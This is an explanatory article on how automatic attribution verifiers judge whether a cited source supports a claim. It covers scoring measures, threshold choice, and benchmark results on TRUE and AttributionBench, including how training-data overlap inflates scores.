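# How accurately automatic verifiers judge whether a source supports a claim

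## What a verifier does and how its agreement with people is scored

An attribution verifier is a model that reads a claim and a source text and returns a verdict, or a score, on whether the text supports the claim. Demand for verifiers grew with search engines and research assistants that write answers from retrieved documents and attach a citation to each statement. The cited page may support the whole statement, support only half of it, or be about something else. People can check this, but they are slow, and *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a cost of about a dollar for each example a person annotates. A single answer can also contain dozens of facts to check. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small verifier of the same name, mentions machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 separate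 facts. Developers therefore use verifiers to filter citations, to score systems on benchmarks, and to supply the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. These uses all assume that the verifier agrees with a careful human reader, and the measured rate of agreement depends partly on how it is calculated.

### Supported, partly supported, unsupported

In an invented example, a report claims that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1931 and cost £2 million to build. It cites a local history page with this passage: "Crowds gathered in May 1931 for the opening of the Harlow Bridge, which replaced the ferry." The passage confirms the date but doesn't mention the cost, so a verifier with three verdicts should return "partly supported". It should return "supported" for a claim about the opening date alone and "unsupported" for a claim about the cost alone.

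Many benchmarks allow only two verdicts and would count the whole bridge claim as unsupported. LLM-AggreFact, the collection of test sets that came with MiniCheck, maps every partial label to "unsupported". The verdict doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Even if the bridge did cost £2 million, that passage would still not support the claim.

Yue and colleagues divide the failures by type instead of degree. They call an answer contradictory when the reference conflicts with it, as when an answer gave Germany's unemployment rate for 2020 as 4.31% and the reference gave 3.81%. They call an answer extrapolatory when the reference has too little information to settle the matter. If a history page gave the bridge's cost as £3 million, the claim would be contradictory. A two-way benchmark would label both types "unsupported", so its scores cannot show whether a verifier catches conflicts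 better than missing details.

### The human standard behind the labels

Much of this work takes its idea of support from the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) standard, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed at Google Research in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to the source, [sentence]."

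The meaning of a sentence often depends on what came before it, so the standard applies to its full meaning in context. For example, as an answer to a question about George Harrison's first solo album, "He was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source has to support that full statement.

Rashkin and colleagues split the annotators' work into two stages. Annotators first read the output without the source and say whether they can understand all of it. If they can, they then see the source and say whether it supports all of the information in the output. The order matters because readers who can see the source tend to fill in gaps in a vague sentence and forgive it. In the second stage, annotators mark the output "not fully attributable" if any part is unsupported, or if it has misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail.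 Five people judged each example, and the reported scores use the majority judgment.

Some cases are hard to label under any rule. For example, a passage might give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim might be "the trilogy runs for 558 minutes". The sum is right, but the reader must add the times, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the times are for the theatrical editions. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether the claim is attributable to the passage, so when a verifier disagrees with the label, it is not obvious which is wrong.

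### Entailment models, trained checkers and LLM judges

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A trained checker is a model, usually small, with further training on claims paired with sources. An LLM judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4, that gets the claim, the source and a written instruction but has no special training for the task.

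The smaller models cannot process a long document at once. AlignScore, a trained checker from 2023, splits the document at sentence boundaries into pieces of roughly 350 words, scores the claim against each piece and keeps the highest score. A claim can score poorly if the evidence for its two halves is in different pieces, because no single piece supports all of it.

A verifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1. To turn it into a verdict, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the claim counts as supported.

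### One table of counts

Comparing the verdicts with the human labels gives four counts, which make up the confusion table. The table below describes a thousand claims, half of them supported. It uses the rates that *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) measured for GPT-4 on one of its seven datasets. The model is old, and the numbers are here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
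|---|---|---|---|
| People say supported | 448 (true positives, TP) | 52 (false negatives, FN) | 500 |
| People say unsupported | 185 (false positives, FP) | 315 (true negatives, TN) | 500 |

Nearly every measure in the literature comes out of these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 37.0% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 10.4% |
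| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 76.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP) | 76.3% |
| Acceptance gap, J | TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (FP + TN) | 0.526 |
| Macro-F1 | average of 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 75.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.526 |

The false-positive rate is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepts. Li and colleagues instead report false positives as a share of all test items, which is 18.5% for this row. Half of the items are unsupported, so the false-positive rate is twice that, or 37%.

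F1 is calculated separately for each label. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims given the label that should have it) and recall (the share of claims that should have the label that were given it). Here, F1 is 79.1% for "supported" and 72.7% for "unsupported". Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The verifier accepts 63.3% of the claims, and people call half of them supported. Two labellers choosing at random at those rates would agree on 50% of the claims. The actual agreement is 76.3%, which is a little over half of the way from 50% to 100%, so kappa is a little over 0.5.

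Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper from Meta, argue that the acceptance gap J, or equivalently balanced accuracy, is the right number for choosing a judge. Suppose two writers differ by some amount in how often they are right. The verifier will report a difference of J times that amount, so with J at 0.526 a real gap of ten points between two report writers shows up as about five. (The same quantity returns when the verdict becomes a training signal.)

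They support this with an example in which two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 all rank B higher, but balanced accuracy ranks A higher, 0.81 to 0.75. The argument for A is sound for comparing violation rates between models. It is less clear for someone who has to act on each verdict, because A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do. In their simulation, balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, against 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. But the simulation draws both error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges would be worse than a coin flip, and developers don't usually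 choose among judges like that.

Kappa is useful for attribution because it lets one compare the verifier's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. Collot and colleagues also reject kappa, because it measures consistency between two labellers when the aim is accuracy against a known truth. But in attribution the "truth" is the majority view of annotators who disagree. *MiniCheck* reports that when three of its authors independently labelled 80 of its training examples, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people) was 0.51 on one half and 0.70 on the other.

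### Thresholds and the area under the curve

The confusion table covers only one threshold. Suppose the same verifier produces scores, and a stricter threshold accepts 350 of the 500 supported claims and 75 of the 500 unsupported ones (these numbers are also invented). The false-positive rate falls from 37% to 15%, and the false-negative rate rises from 10.4% to 30%. Balanced accuracy only moves from 76.3% to 77.5%, even though users would see far fewer unsupported claims accepted and many more supported claims rejected.

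The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of supported claims accepted against the share of unsupported claims accepted at every possible threshold, and ROC AUC is the area under it. With only the two thresholds above, joined by straight lines to the corners, the area is 0.825. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counted as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. If a verifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts, ROC AUC equals balanced accuracy.

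*TRUE* (2022), a benchmark of factual consistency, recommends reporting ROC AUC, which has the advantage that nobody has to pick a threshold. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, objects that users do have to pick one. He took eleven scoring methods and nine datasets from TRUE, fitted each method's threshold on eight of the datasets, and measured accuracy on the ninth. An entailment model had the highest average AUC, 81.5 against 80.7 for a method based on question answering, but the question-answering method was more accurate, 75.0 against 74.0. Averaged over all the methods, AUC was 73.9 and accuracy was 64.0.

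A good AUC does not guarantee a good threshold on new data. But some of the changes in ranking that Opitz reports probably reflect the behavior of plain accuracy more than that of AUC. On one dataset BLEU, which crudely counts overlapping words, has an AUC of 49.3, which is chance, but an accuracy of 89.8%, the second-highest rank of eleven. Four methods have exactly that accuracy, which is almost certainly the score for giving every item the same verdict in a dataset where most items have the same label. On another dataset BLEU's accuracy is 18.5%.

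### "False positive" in the opposite sense

Many papers count an unsupported claim as the positive case, the way a medical test counts a disease. In those papers, a false positive is a supported claim that the detector flags by mistake, which is a false negative in the table above.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows why it matters which outcome counts as a positive. Its detector, the best of five training runs, flagged 916 of 2,700 responses. Human annotators had found unsupported content in 740 of those and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 bad responses and correctly left 1,581 clean ones alone. The paper counts a flag as a positive, so its false positives are the 176 clean responses that were flagged, or 10.0% of all clean responses. For a verifier that accepts or rejects claims, a positive is an acceptance, so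 the false positives are the 203 bad responses that got through, or 21.5% of all bad responses. Comparing the 10.0% with other verifiers' false acceptance rates would make the detector look about twice as strict as it is.

*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) likewise sets a limit on the false-negative rate, meaning the share of unfaithful answers that pass. *MiniCheck* uses "false positive" in both senses. Its formulas label supported claims 1, so a false positive is an unsupported claim that the verifier accepts. But its introduction asks for a low false-positive rate "as most generated statements are correct", which only makes sense if a false positive is a supported claim that the verifier rejects.

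Accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1, kappa and ROC AUC are the same under either convention. For example, *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) labels hallucinated passages 1 and gives more suspicious text higher scores, so its AUC needs no conversion. The two error rates swap. Precision and single-label F1 change to new values, as the 79.1% and 72.7% above show.

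### What a verdict is worth when most claims are right

The verifier in the table accepts 89.6% of supported claims and 37% of unsupported ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 claims from a writer whose claims are supported 90% of the time. It accepts about 806 of the 900 supported claims and 37 of the 100 unsupported ones, so about 96% of the 843 claims it accepts are supported.

The verifier rejects 94 supported claims and 63 unsupported ones, so if an editor deleted every rejected claim, about 60% of the deletions would be mistakes. Of the claims it accepts, 96% are supported, but 90% of the writer's claims were supported before filtering. The filter therefore cuts the unsupported share from 10% to a little over 4%.

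If a fraction p of the writer's claims are supported, the supported share of accepted claims is 0.896p / (0.896p + 0.37(1 − p)), and the supported share of rejected claims is 0.104p / (0.104p + 0.63(1 − p)).

| Writer is right | Accepted claims that are supported | Rejected claims that are supported | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 14% | 76% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 91% | 40% | 84% | 0.52 |
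| 90% | 96% | 60% | 87% | 0.42 |
| 95% | 98% | 76% | 88% | 0.30 |

The verifier is the same in every row, and its balanced accuracy stays at 76.3%. Its accuracy rises down the table, but when 90% of the claims are supported, it scores 87%, while a verifier that accepted every claim would score 90%.

A writer who is right nine times in ten is realistic. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracies from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search on DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a corpus of annotated model answers, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports unsupported content in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses but 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's.

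Benchmarks with balanced labels correspond to the top row, where a rejection is right 86% of the time. Rejections are less reliable than that in the 90% row. Li and colleagues reasonably balanced their labels so that neither would dominate training or the F1 score, and balancing does not distort the two error rates. But it fixes p at one half, and the reliability of a single verdict depends on p. Balanced labels also make accuracy equal to balanced accuracy, and kappa equal to J, which hides the fact that accuracy and kappa change with the mix of labels while balanced accuracy and J do not. LLM-AggreFact leaves its test sets unbalanced, with unsupported claims making up 10% to 77% of each, but it reports balanced accuracy, which removes the effect of the mix.

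The calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates on the benchmark carry over to the writer's claims, which may not be true. A strong writer's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle, such as a shifted date or a dropped qualification, and a verifier that accepts 37% of a benchmark's unsupported claims could well accept a larger share of those.

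## Entailment models and AlignScore on the TRUE benchmark

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested verifiers on one kind of text at a time, such as summaries or chatbot replies, so it was hard to tell whether a verifier that worked on one kind would work on another. Honovich and colleagues built *TRUE* to find out. They put 11 existing datasets into one format, where each example has a source text, a shorter text that makes claims about it, and a human label for whether the source supports everything factual in the shorter text. Opinions and small talk don't count as factual.

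### Eleven datasets, two labels

Five of the datasets contain news summaries, mostly machine-written. In FRANK and the two QAGS sets, annotators judged each sentence, and TRUE counts a summary as supported only if every sentence is. In SummEval, annotators rated summaries from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as supported only if all three expert annotators gave it a 5. For MNBM, TRUE uses the majority view of three annotators on whether the summary contains a hallucination.

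Three datasets, Q², BEGIN and DialFact, contain replies from dialogue systems that draw on a passage. Three researchers labelled the Q² replies, with only one judging each reply. BEGIN and DialFact had finer labels, which TRUE reduces to two. Replies labelled "entailed" or "supported" count as supported, and all others count as unsupported, including those that are generic or lack enough evidence.

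FEVER and VitaminC are fact-checking datasets based on Wikipedia. VitaminC uses edits to articles, so the sentence before an edit often supports a claim that the sentence after it refutes. PAWS has pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning. In one pair, one sentence has Tommy Lee producing and Michael Beinhorn on drums, and the other swaps their roles. PAWS is an odd fit for testing support because its labels mark paraphrases, and a sentence that leaves out half of the source is a poor paraphrase but is fully supported. Honovich and colleagues kept PAWS because its non-paraphrases usually contradict the original.

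The table gives each dataset's size and share of supported items, along with the ROC AUC (times 100, so chance is 50) of three leading methods and a crude count of shared words.

| Dataset | Text to check | Items | Supported | T5 entailment model | SummaC | Q² method | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | summaries | 671 | 33% | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 76.1 |
| SummEval | summaries | 1,600 | 82% | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 61.4 |
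| MNBM | summaries | 2,500 | 10% | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 46.2 |
| QAGS-CNNDM | summaries | 235 | 48% | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 63.8 |
| QAGS-XSum | summaries | 239 | 49% | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 51.1 |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 836 | 34% | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.4 |
| Q² | dialogue | 1,088 | 58% | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 65.9 |
| DialFact | dialogue | 8,689 | 39% | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 72.3 |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 8,000 | 44% | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 51.1 |
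| FEVER | fact-checking | 18,209 | 35% | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| VitaminC | fact-checking | 63,054 | 50% | 88.3 | 97.9 | 81.4 | 61.4 |
| Average without FEVER and VitaminC | | | | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 63.8 |

### What the three leading methods scored

The T5 entailment model is T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model, further trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of text pairs that people wrote to be hard for earlier models. It takes the whole source and the whole claim as one input, and its score is the probability it assigns to entailment. SummaC uses a much smaller entailment model to compare every sentence of the claim with every sentence of the source, then averages each claim sentence's best score. The Q² method, which shares its name with the dataset, generates questions whose answers are phrases in the claim, answers them from the source, and checks whether the two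 sets of answers agree.

The three averages are too close to rank. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) give 95% confidence intervals for them in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*. The T5 model's interval runs from 80.6 to 82.4, and the other two averages fall inside it or within a tenth of a point of it. But the methods fail on different items. When Honovich and colleagues averaged the three scores for each item, the AUC rose to 86.0.

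The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The T5 model scores 89.4 on FRANK but 72.7 on the Q² dialogues, and the Q² method scores lowest on MNBM, at 68.7. On BEGIN, counting shared words beats all three methods, because unsupported replies share far fewer words with the passage than supported ones do. A good score on BEGIN is therefore weak evidence that a verifier does more than match words. On PAWS, word counting is at chance because both kinds of pair share about 93% of their words.

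The T5 model's accuracy was only 74.0% when Opitz fitted its threshold on other datasets, compared with an AUC of 81.5. Most of this gap exists because AUC and accuracy measure different things. Fitting the threshold on other data explains little of it, since the model's accuracy averaged 74.7% over the nine datasets even when Honovich and colleagues tuned the threshold on the same data.

Honovich and colleagues reread 80 items on which all three methods disagreed with the human label, and judged the label mistaken in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 items, they found 10 mistaken labels. A perfect verifier would therefore lose points on TRUE, perhaps quite a few. The methods also made real errors. For example, all three accepted the claim that "philately" is a French word, when the source calls it the English version of a French word. Scores also dropped on sources longer than 200 tokens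 (words or pieces of words), which is short for a web page that a research assistant might cite.

### How the T5 model became a measure of citation support

Other researchers adopted a different model from the one in the table, Google's *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, which first appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in December 2022. Its card, Hugging Face's *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, lists six training sets used in place of ANLI: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, SciTail, PAWS and VitaminC. The 81.5 does not describe this model, although researchers often call it "TRUE" and its card gives the TRUE paper as the citation.

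Its main route into citation research was ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built to replace slow human checks. A system answers a question and cites up to three passages of 100 words for each sentence. The T5 model then produces two scores:

- Citation recall is 1 for a sentence if the sentence has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise it is 0.
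- Citation precision is 1 for a citation if the sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if the passage doesn't entail the sentence by itself and the remaining passages still entail it without that passage.

In the Harlow Bridge example, suppose the claim about the date and cost cites two pages, one with both facts and one with only the date. Recall is 1. The second page can't support the claim alone, and the first still supports it if the second is removed, so ALCE counts the second page as irrelevant even though it confirms half of the claim. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses this kind of partial support.

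Gao and colleagues report that the automatic scores correlate strongly with human judgments. They also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and used the verifier to keep the one with the highest automatic recall, which raised citation recall on factual questions from 73.6 to 84.8. The same T5 model picked and graded the answers, so part of the gain could come from citations it wrongly accepted. But human judges also found an improvement, so at least some of the gain was real.

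Later work adopted ALCE's definitions. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) gives a sentence a fixed reward if an entailment model finds that its cited passages entail it, and an equal penalty if not. Its reward for precision follows ALCE's rule. *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) reports one of the few direct checks against human labels. An entailment model listed as True-9B agreed with annotators on 84% of items in each of two test sets. GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 83% and 90%, and ChatGPT on 66% and 77%. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and agreement rates don't show how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives.

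### How AlignScore computes a score

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the idea that many language tasks involve a similar judgment, whether the information in one text is present in another. Its training data come from seven such tasks: entailment, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase detection, rating the similarity of sentences, information retrieval, and summarization. According to Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, each training example is converted into a context and a claim with a label. The label is binary, three-way (aligned, contradictory or neutral), or a number between 0 and 1, depending on the original task.

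Some tasks, such as question answering, need extra steps because their datasets often include only correct answers. One model rewrites each question and answer as a statement, and another generates wrong answers from the passage with the correct answer masked out. Taking up to 500,000 examples from each of more than 30 datasets produced 4.7 million pairs for training RoBERTa, a model about one-thirtieth the size of T5-11B.

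To score a claim against a long source, AlignScore does the following:

1. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens.
2. It splits the claim into sentences.
3. It scores every sentence against every chunk, using the probability of the "aligned" label.
4. For each sentence it keeps the highest score over all the chunks.
5. It averages those highest scores over the sentences.

Each sentence in the claim is given its highest score against any chunk, and the claim's score is the average of these sentence scores.

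Taking the maximum makes sense because a sentence needs support from only one place. However, a longer source gives an unsupported sentence more chances of a spurious match. If the model wrongly gave a high score to 2% of unrelated chunks, independently of one another, an unsupported sentence would have an 18% chance of getting at least one high score in a ten-chunk source.

### What the mean hides

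Averaging over sentences causes a bigger problem. If AlignScore gave 0.97 to four sentences of a summary and 0.05 to a fifth that the source doesn't support (the numbers are invented), the mean would be 0.79. If the summary had ten sentences, nine of them at 0.97, the mean would be 0.88, so the same mistake lowers the score less in a longer summary.

A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. Another summary might have three sentences, all supported but worded quite differently from the source, so that each scores 0.75. Its mean of 0.75 is lower than the 0.79 of the summary with an unsupported sentence, so any threshold that accepts the fully supported summary also accepts the other one.

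Using the lowest sentence score instead of the mean would give 0.05 and 0.75, which is the right order. It would also match how TRUE labels FRANK and QAGS summaries, where one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported. Honovich and colleagues suggest this change for methods that average, but warn that it would reject more supported claims. This problem grows with the length of the summary. If a verifier gives a low score to one in ten supported sentences, and the errors are independent, using the lowest score would reject 41% of fully supported five-sentence summaries.

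TRUE doesn't test the weakness on long text much, since the text to check averages 21 tokens or fewer in eight of its 11 datasets. AlignScore's lowest score on TRUE, 71.4, is on SummEval, which has the longest summaries, at 63 tokens on average. But it scores 89.6 on QAGS-CNNDM, where summaries average 49 tokens, so average length can't fully explain the low score. Checking a report one sentence at a time, as ALCE does, avoids the problem.

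### Cleaner data, synthetic data and a smaller model

Wang and colleagues reran AlignScore on TRUE and got an average AUC of 86.2 over all 11 datasets. They left out some text clean-up that the original used, such as capitalizing the first letter, and say this is why their AlignScore results on a summarization benchmark were lower than the published ones.

Wang and colleagues examined AlignScore's training data and found it noisy. Some of the invented "wrong" answers matched the right answer, which taught the model to reject supported claims. The statements rewritten from question-answer pairs were often poor, and joining the question to the answer worked better. They filtered out the bad pairs, dropped four datasets, and kept 20,000 examples from each of the others, leaving about 10% of the original data. They then trained DeBERTa, a model similar in size to RoBERTa, on this data plus examples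 with altered names and numbers. The resulting model, LIM-RA, scored 87.0 on TRUE.

In their own comparisons, much of the improvement over AlignScore came from the starting model, although their paper's title attributes it to the smaller dataset. Averaged over TRUE and two summarization benchmarks, AlignScore scored 83.2 and RoBERTa trained on the cleaned 10% scored 84.1. A publicly available DeBERTa entailment model scored 82.1 without any of this training and 86.0 after training on the cleaned data. So cleaning and shrinking the data added about one point with the architecture held fixed. The finding that 90% of the pairs added nothing is still useful.

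LIM-RA's gain over AlignScore on TRUE is also narrower than the average suggests. Over the eight datasets outside PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC, LIM-RA averages 83.3 and AlignScore 82.0. That difference comes entirely from SummEval, where LIM-RA scores 84.8 and AlignScore 71.4. On the other seven, AlignScore is slightly ahead, 83.6 to 83.1. The evidence for LIM-RA is stronger outside TRUE, including on answers written by large language models, where it scored 73.2 against AlignScore's 68.5.

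Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, replaced human-written training data with machine-written data. One language model wrote passages in 38 genres, such as recipes, legal documents and support forums. A larger model, tuned on the entailment dataset MNLI, then wrote a claim about each passage along with a label. The dataset, GNLI, has about 685,000 examples. Three of the researchers labelled 500 of them by hand. The synthetic label matched the majority label in 80% of the examples that had one, and in 90% of those where all three agreed.

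Despite those label errors, training on GNLI worked well, and it helped small models the most. On TRUE, T5 with 60 million parameters averaged 72.1 after training on GNLI and 65.2 after training on the best alternative single dataset. For T5-11B, the averages were 85.8 and 83.7. A mixture of three existing entailment datasets reached 85.7 at that size, so for a large model, varied training data seems to provide most of GNLI's benefit.

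Steen and colleagues kept the training data mostly as it was and made three changes to a DeBERTa entailment model with 350 million parameters:

- They added phrases that need no support, such as personal remarks, to training examples without changing the label. Entailment models tend to reject a reply like "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes" because the source doesn't mention the speaker's tastes.
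- They subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment.
- They ran the model 15 times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the results.

Together these raised the average on nine datasets from 79.8 to 83.2, above the T5 model's 81.5. The largest gains were in dialogue, where the DialFact score rose from 81.8 to 92.5. Scores also rose by two to four points on three of the five summary datasets, but the smaller model's average over all five is still about three points below T5's.

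The subtraction helped because a high contradiction score was a much more reliable sign of an unsupported claim than a low entailment score. The model gave about 2,700 supported items an entailment score near zero, but it classified almost all of them as neutral, not contradictory. The subtraction may help less with checking citations. A chatbot's reply may get a neutral verdict only because it includes a friendly aside, but a sentence in a report often gets one because the source lacks the information, which a checker needs to catch.

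### Training data that overlaps with the test

Several of these verifiers were trained on datasets that are also part of TRUE. Honovich and colleagues left FEVER and VitaminC out of their average because SummaC's entailment model was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. AlignScore, LIM-RA and the released T5 model were trained on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS. The training and test items may still be different, since TRUE uses FEVER's development portion and models are normally trained on the training portion. But a model can learn patterns left by the people or procedures that made the dataset, which can raise its score on the test items. For example, Hosseini and colleagues found that T5-11B got 73% of ANLI's test items right after training on ANLI, but only 55% after training on MNLI.

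AlignScore's advantage over entailment models on TRUE depends on the dataset. It scores 98.3 on PAWS and 98.4 on VitaminC, while the ANLI-trained T5 model scores 86.4 and 88.3. On FEVER, AlignScore shows no advantage, scoring 94.9 against 95.1 for T5-11B trained only on MNLI.

The next table compares averages over all 11 datasets with averages over the eight left after excluding PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC. Most of the eight-dataset averages are calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

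| Verifier | Trained on TRUE's datasets | All 11 | Eight without PAWS, FEVER, VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B on ANLI | no | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| T5-11B on MNLI, ANLI and WANLI | no | 85.7 | 83.6 |
| T5-11B on GNLI | no | 85.8 | 84.1 |
| T5 with 770 million parameters on GNLI | no | 84.7 | 83.3 |
| SummaC | VitaminC, FEVER | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| AlignScore | PAWS, FEVER, VitaminC | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| LIM-RA | PAWS, FEVER, VitaminC | 87.0 | 83.3 |
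| Steen and colleagues' DeBERTa | FEVER | not reported | 82.3 |

Models that hadn't trained on these three datasets lose between 1.4 and 2.3 points when the three are removed, because they are somewhat easier for all the models, while SummaC, AlignScore and LIM-RA lose between 3.4 and 4.2. The overlap therefore adds roughly two points to an 11-dataset average, as much as many of the improvements that papers report. It also changes the ranking. AlignScore, a far smaller and cheaper model than GNLI's T5-11B, averages higher than it across all 11 datasets but two points lower across the remaining eight.

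The training data for *TrueTeacher* (2023), which has the highest TRUE scores of this group, overlap with the benchmark in a subtler way. They are machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which a 540-billion-parameter language model labelled as consistent or not. Adding them to ANLI raised T5-11B's score from 82.7 to 87.8, above the 84.9 of the model that supplied the labels. FRANK, SummEval and one of the QAGS sets also use summaries of articles from that news collection, and *TrueTeacher* gives this match as one possible reason for the gain. Hosseini and colleagues also trained T5-11B on the TrueTeacher data and got 88.1, compared with 85.8 when they used GNLI. The advantage is real for checking news summaries, but it may not carry over to citations of scientific papers or government reports.

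## AttributionBench: false positives and false negatives on seven datasets

Few of the claims in TRUE are sentences that a system wrote with a citation attached. In early 2024, Li and colleagues at Ohio State University built AttributionBench from datasets that are closer to that case. Most of its claims are sentences from chatbots and AI search engines, each paired with the passage it cites. People had already judged whether each passage supports its sentence.

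### Four datasets for training, three held back

| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Training claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Answers by GPT-4 and Bing Chat to questions that experts in 32 fields wrote; the same experts judged the answers | 4,442 | 612 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Answers by four AI search engines | 4,784 | 600 |
| AttributedQA | Short answers by Google's PaLM, which ChatGPT expanded into sentences, with Wikipedia passages | 2,000 | 230 |
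| LFQA | Paragraph-length answers by WebGPT, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca | 2,096 | 168 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies, from the same source as the BEGIN set in TRUE | none | 436 |
| HAGRID | Answers by GPT-3.5, with Wikipedia passages | none | 1,088 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | Answers by New Bing | none | 162 |

Some of the original datasets have two labels and others have three, such as full, partial and no support. Li and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if it had the top label in its own dataset, so partially supported claims count as unsupported. They then sampled the claims so that half of each test set is supported.

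The first four datasets provide training claims and the test claims that Li and colleagues call in-distribution. The other three provide only test claims, to show how well a verifier trained on the first four works on unfamiliar data. Unless noted otherwise, the verifier receives only the claim and the cited text.

### Reading the false-positive column

The paper's tables give false positives and false negatives as percentages of all test claims. Half the claims are supported and half are not, so doubling a figure gives the false-positive or false-negative rate. When GPT-4 answered without reasoning first on ExpertQA, 32.8% of the 612 claims (201) were false positives, a false-positive rate of about 66%.

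The macro-F1 of 56.5 in the same row confirms this reading, because 201 false positives and 49 false negatives produce that score. If GPT-4 had accepted only 32.8% of the unsupported claims and rejected 8% of the supported ones, macro-F1 would be about 79.

The 37% in the earlier confusion table is the rate for GPT-4 with reasoning on HAGRID.

### GPT-4 accepts too much and the T5 model rejects too much

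The next table converts the results for four of the verifiers into false-positive and false-negative rates, in that order in each cell. GPT-4 is the November 2023 version, and "with reasoning" means the prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict. The T5 model is an 11-billion-parameter entailment model that appears in the paper as T5-XXL-TRUE. It is almost certainly the released Google model that ALCE uses. The last column is GPT-3.5 after training on AttributionBench's training claims.

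| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with reasoning | T5 entailment model | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 66% / 16% | 53% / 28% | 36% / 55% | 38% / 40% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 66% / 7% | 39% / 17% | 32% / 31% | 13% / 23% |
| AttributedQA | 31% / 6% | 20% / 16% | 16% / 14% | 17% / 15% |
| LFQA | 46% / 8% | 30% / 10% | 2% / 36% | 13% / 19% |
| BEGIN | 39% / 4% | 37% / 7% | 10% / 17% | 22% / 4% |
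| AttrEval-GenSearch | 28% / 2% | 16% / 17% | 5% / 41% | 10% / 27% |
| HAGRID | 48% / 6% | 37% / 10% | 29% / 14% | 34% / 10% |
| Average of the seven | 46% / 7% | 33% / 15% | 18% / 30% | 21% / 20% |

GPT-4 without reasoning accepts nearly half of the unsupported claims and rejects very few supported ones. On four of the seven datasets, the T5 model rejects supported claims more often than it accepts unsupported ones. On LFQA, it rejects 30 of the 84 supported claims and accepts 2 of the 84 unsupported ones.

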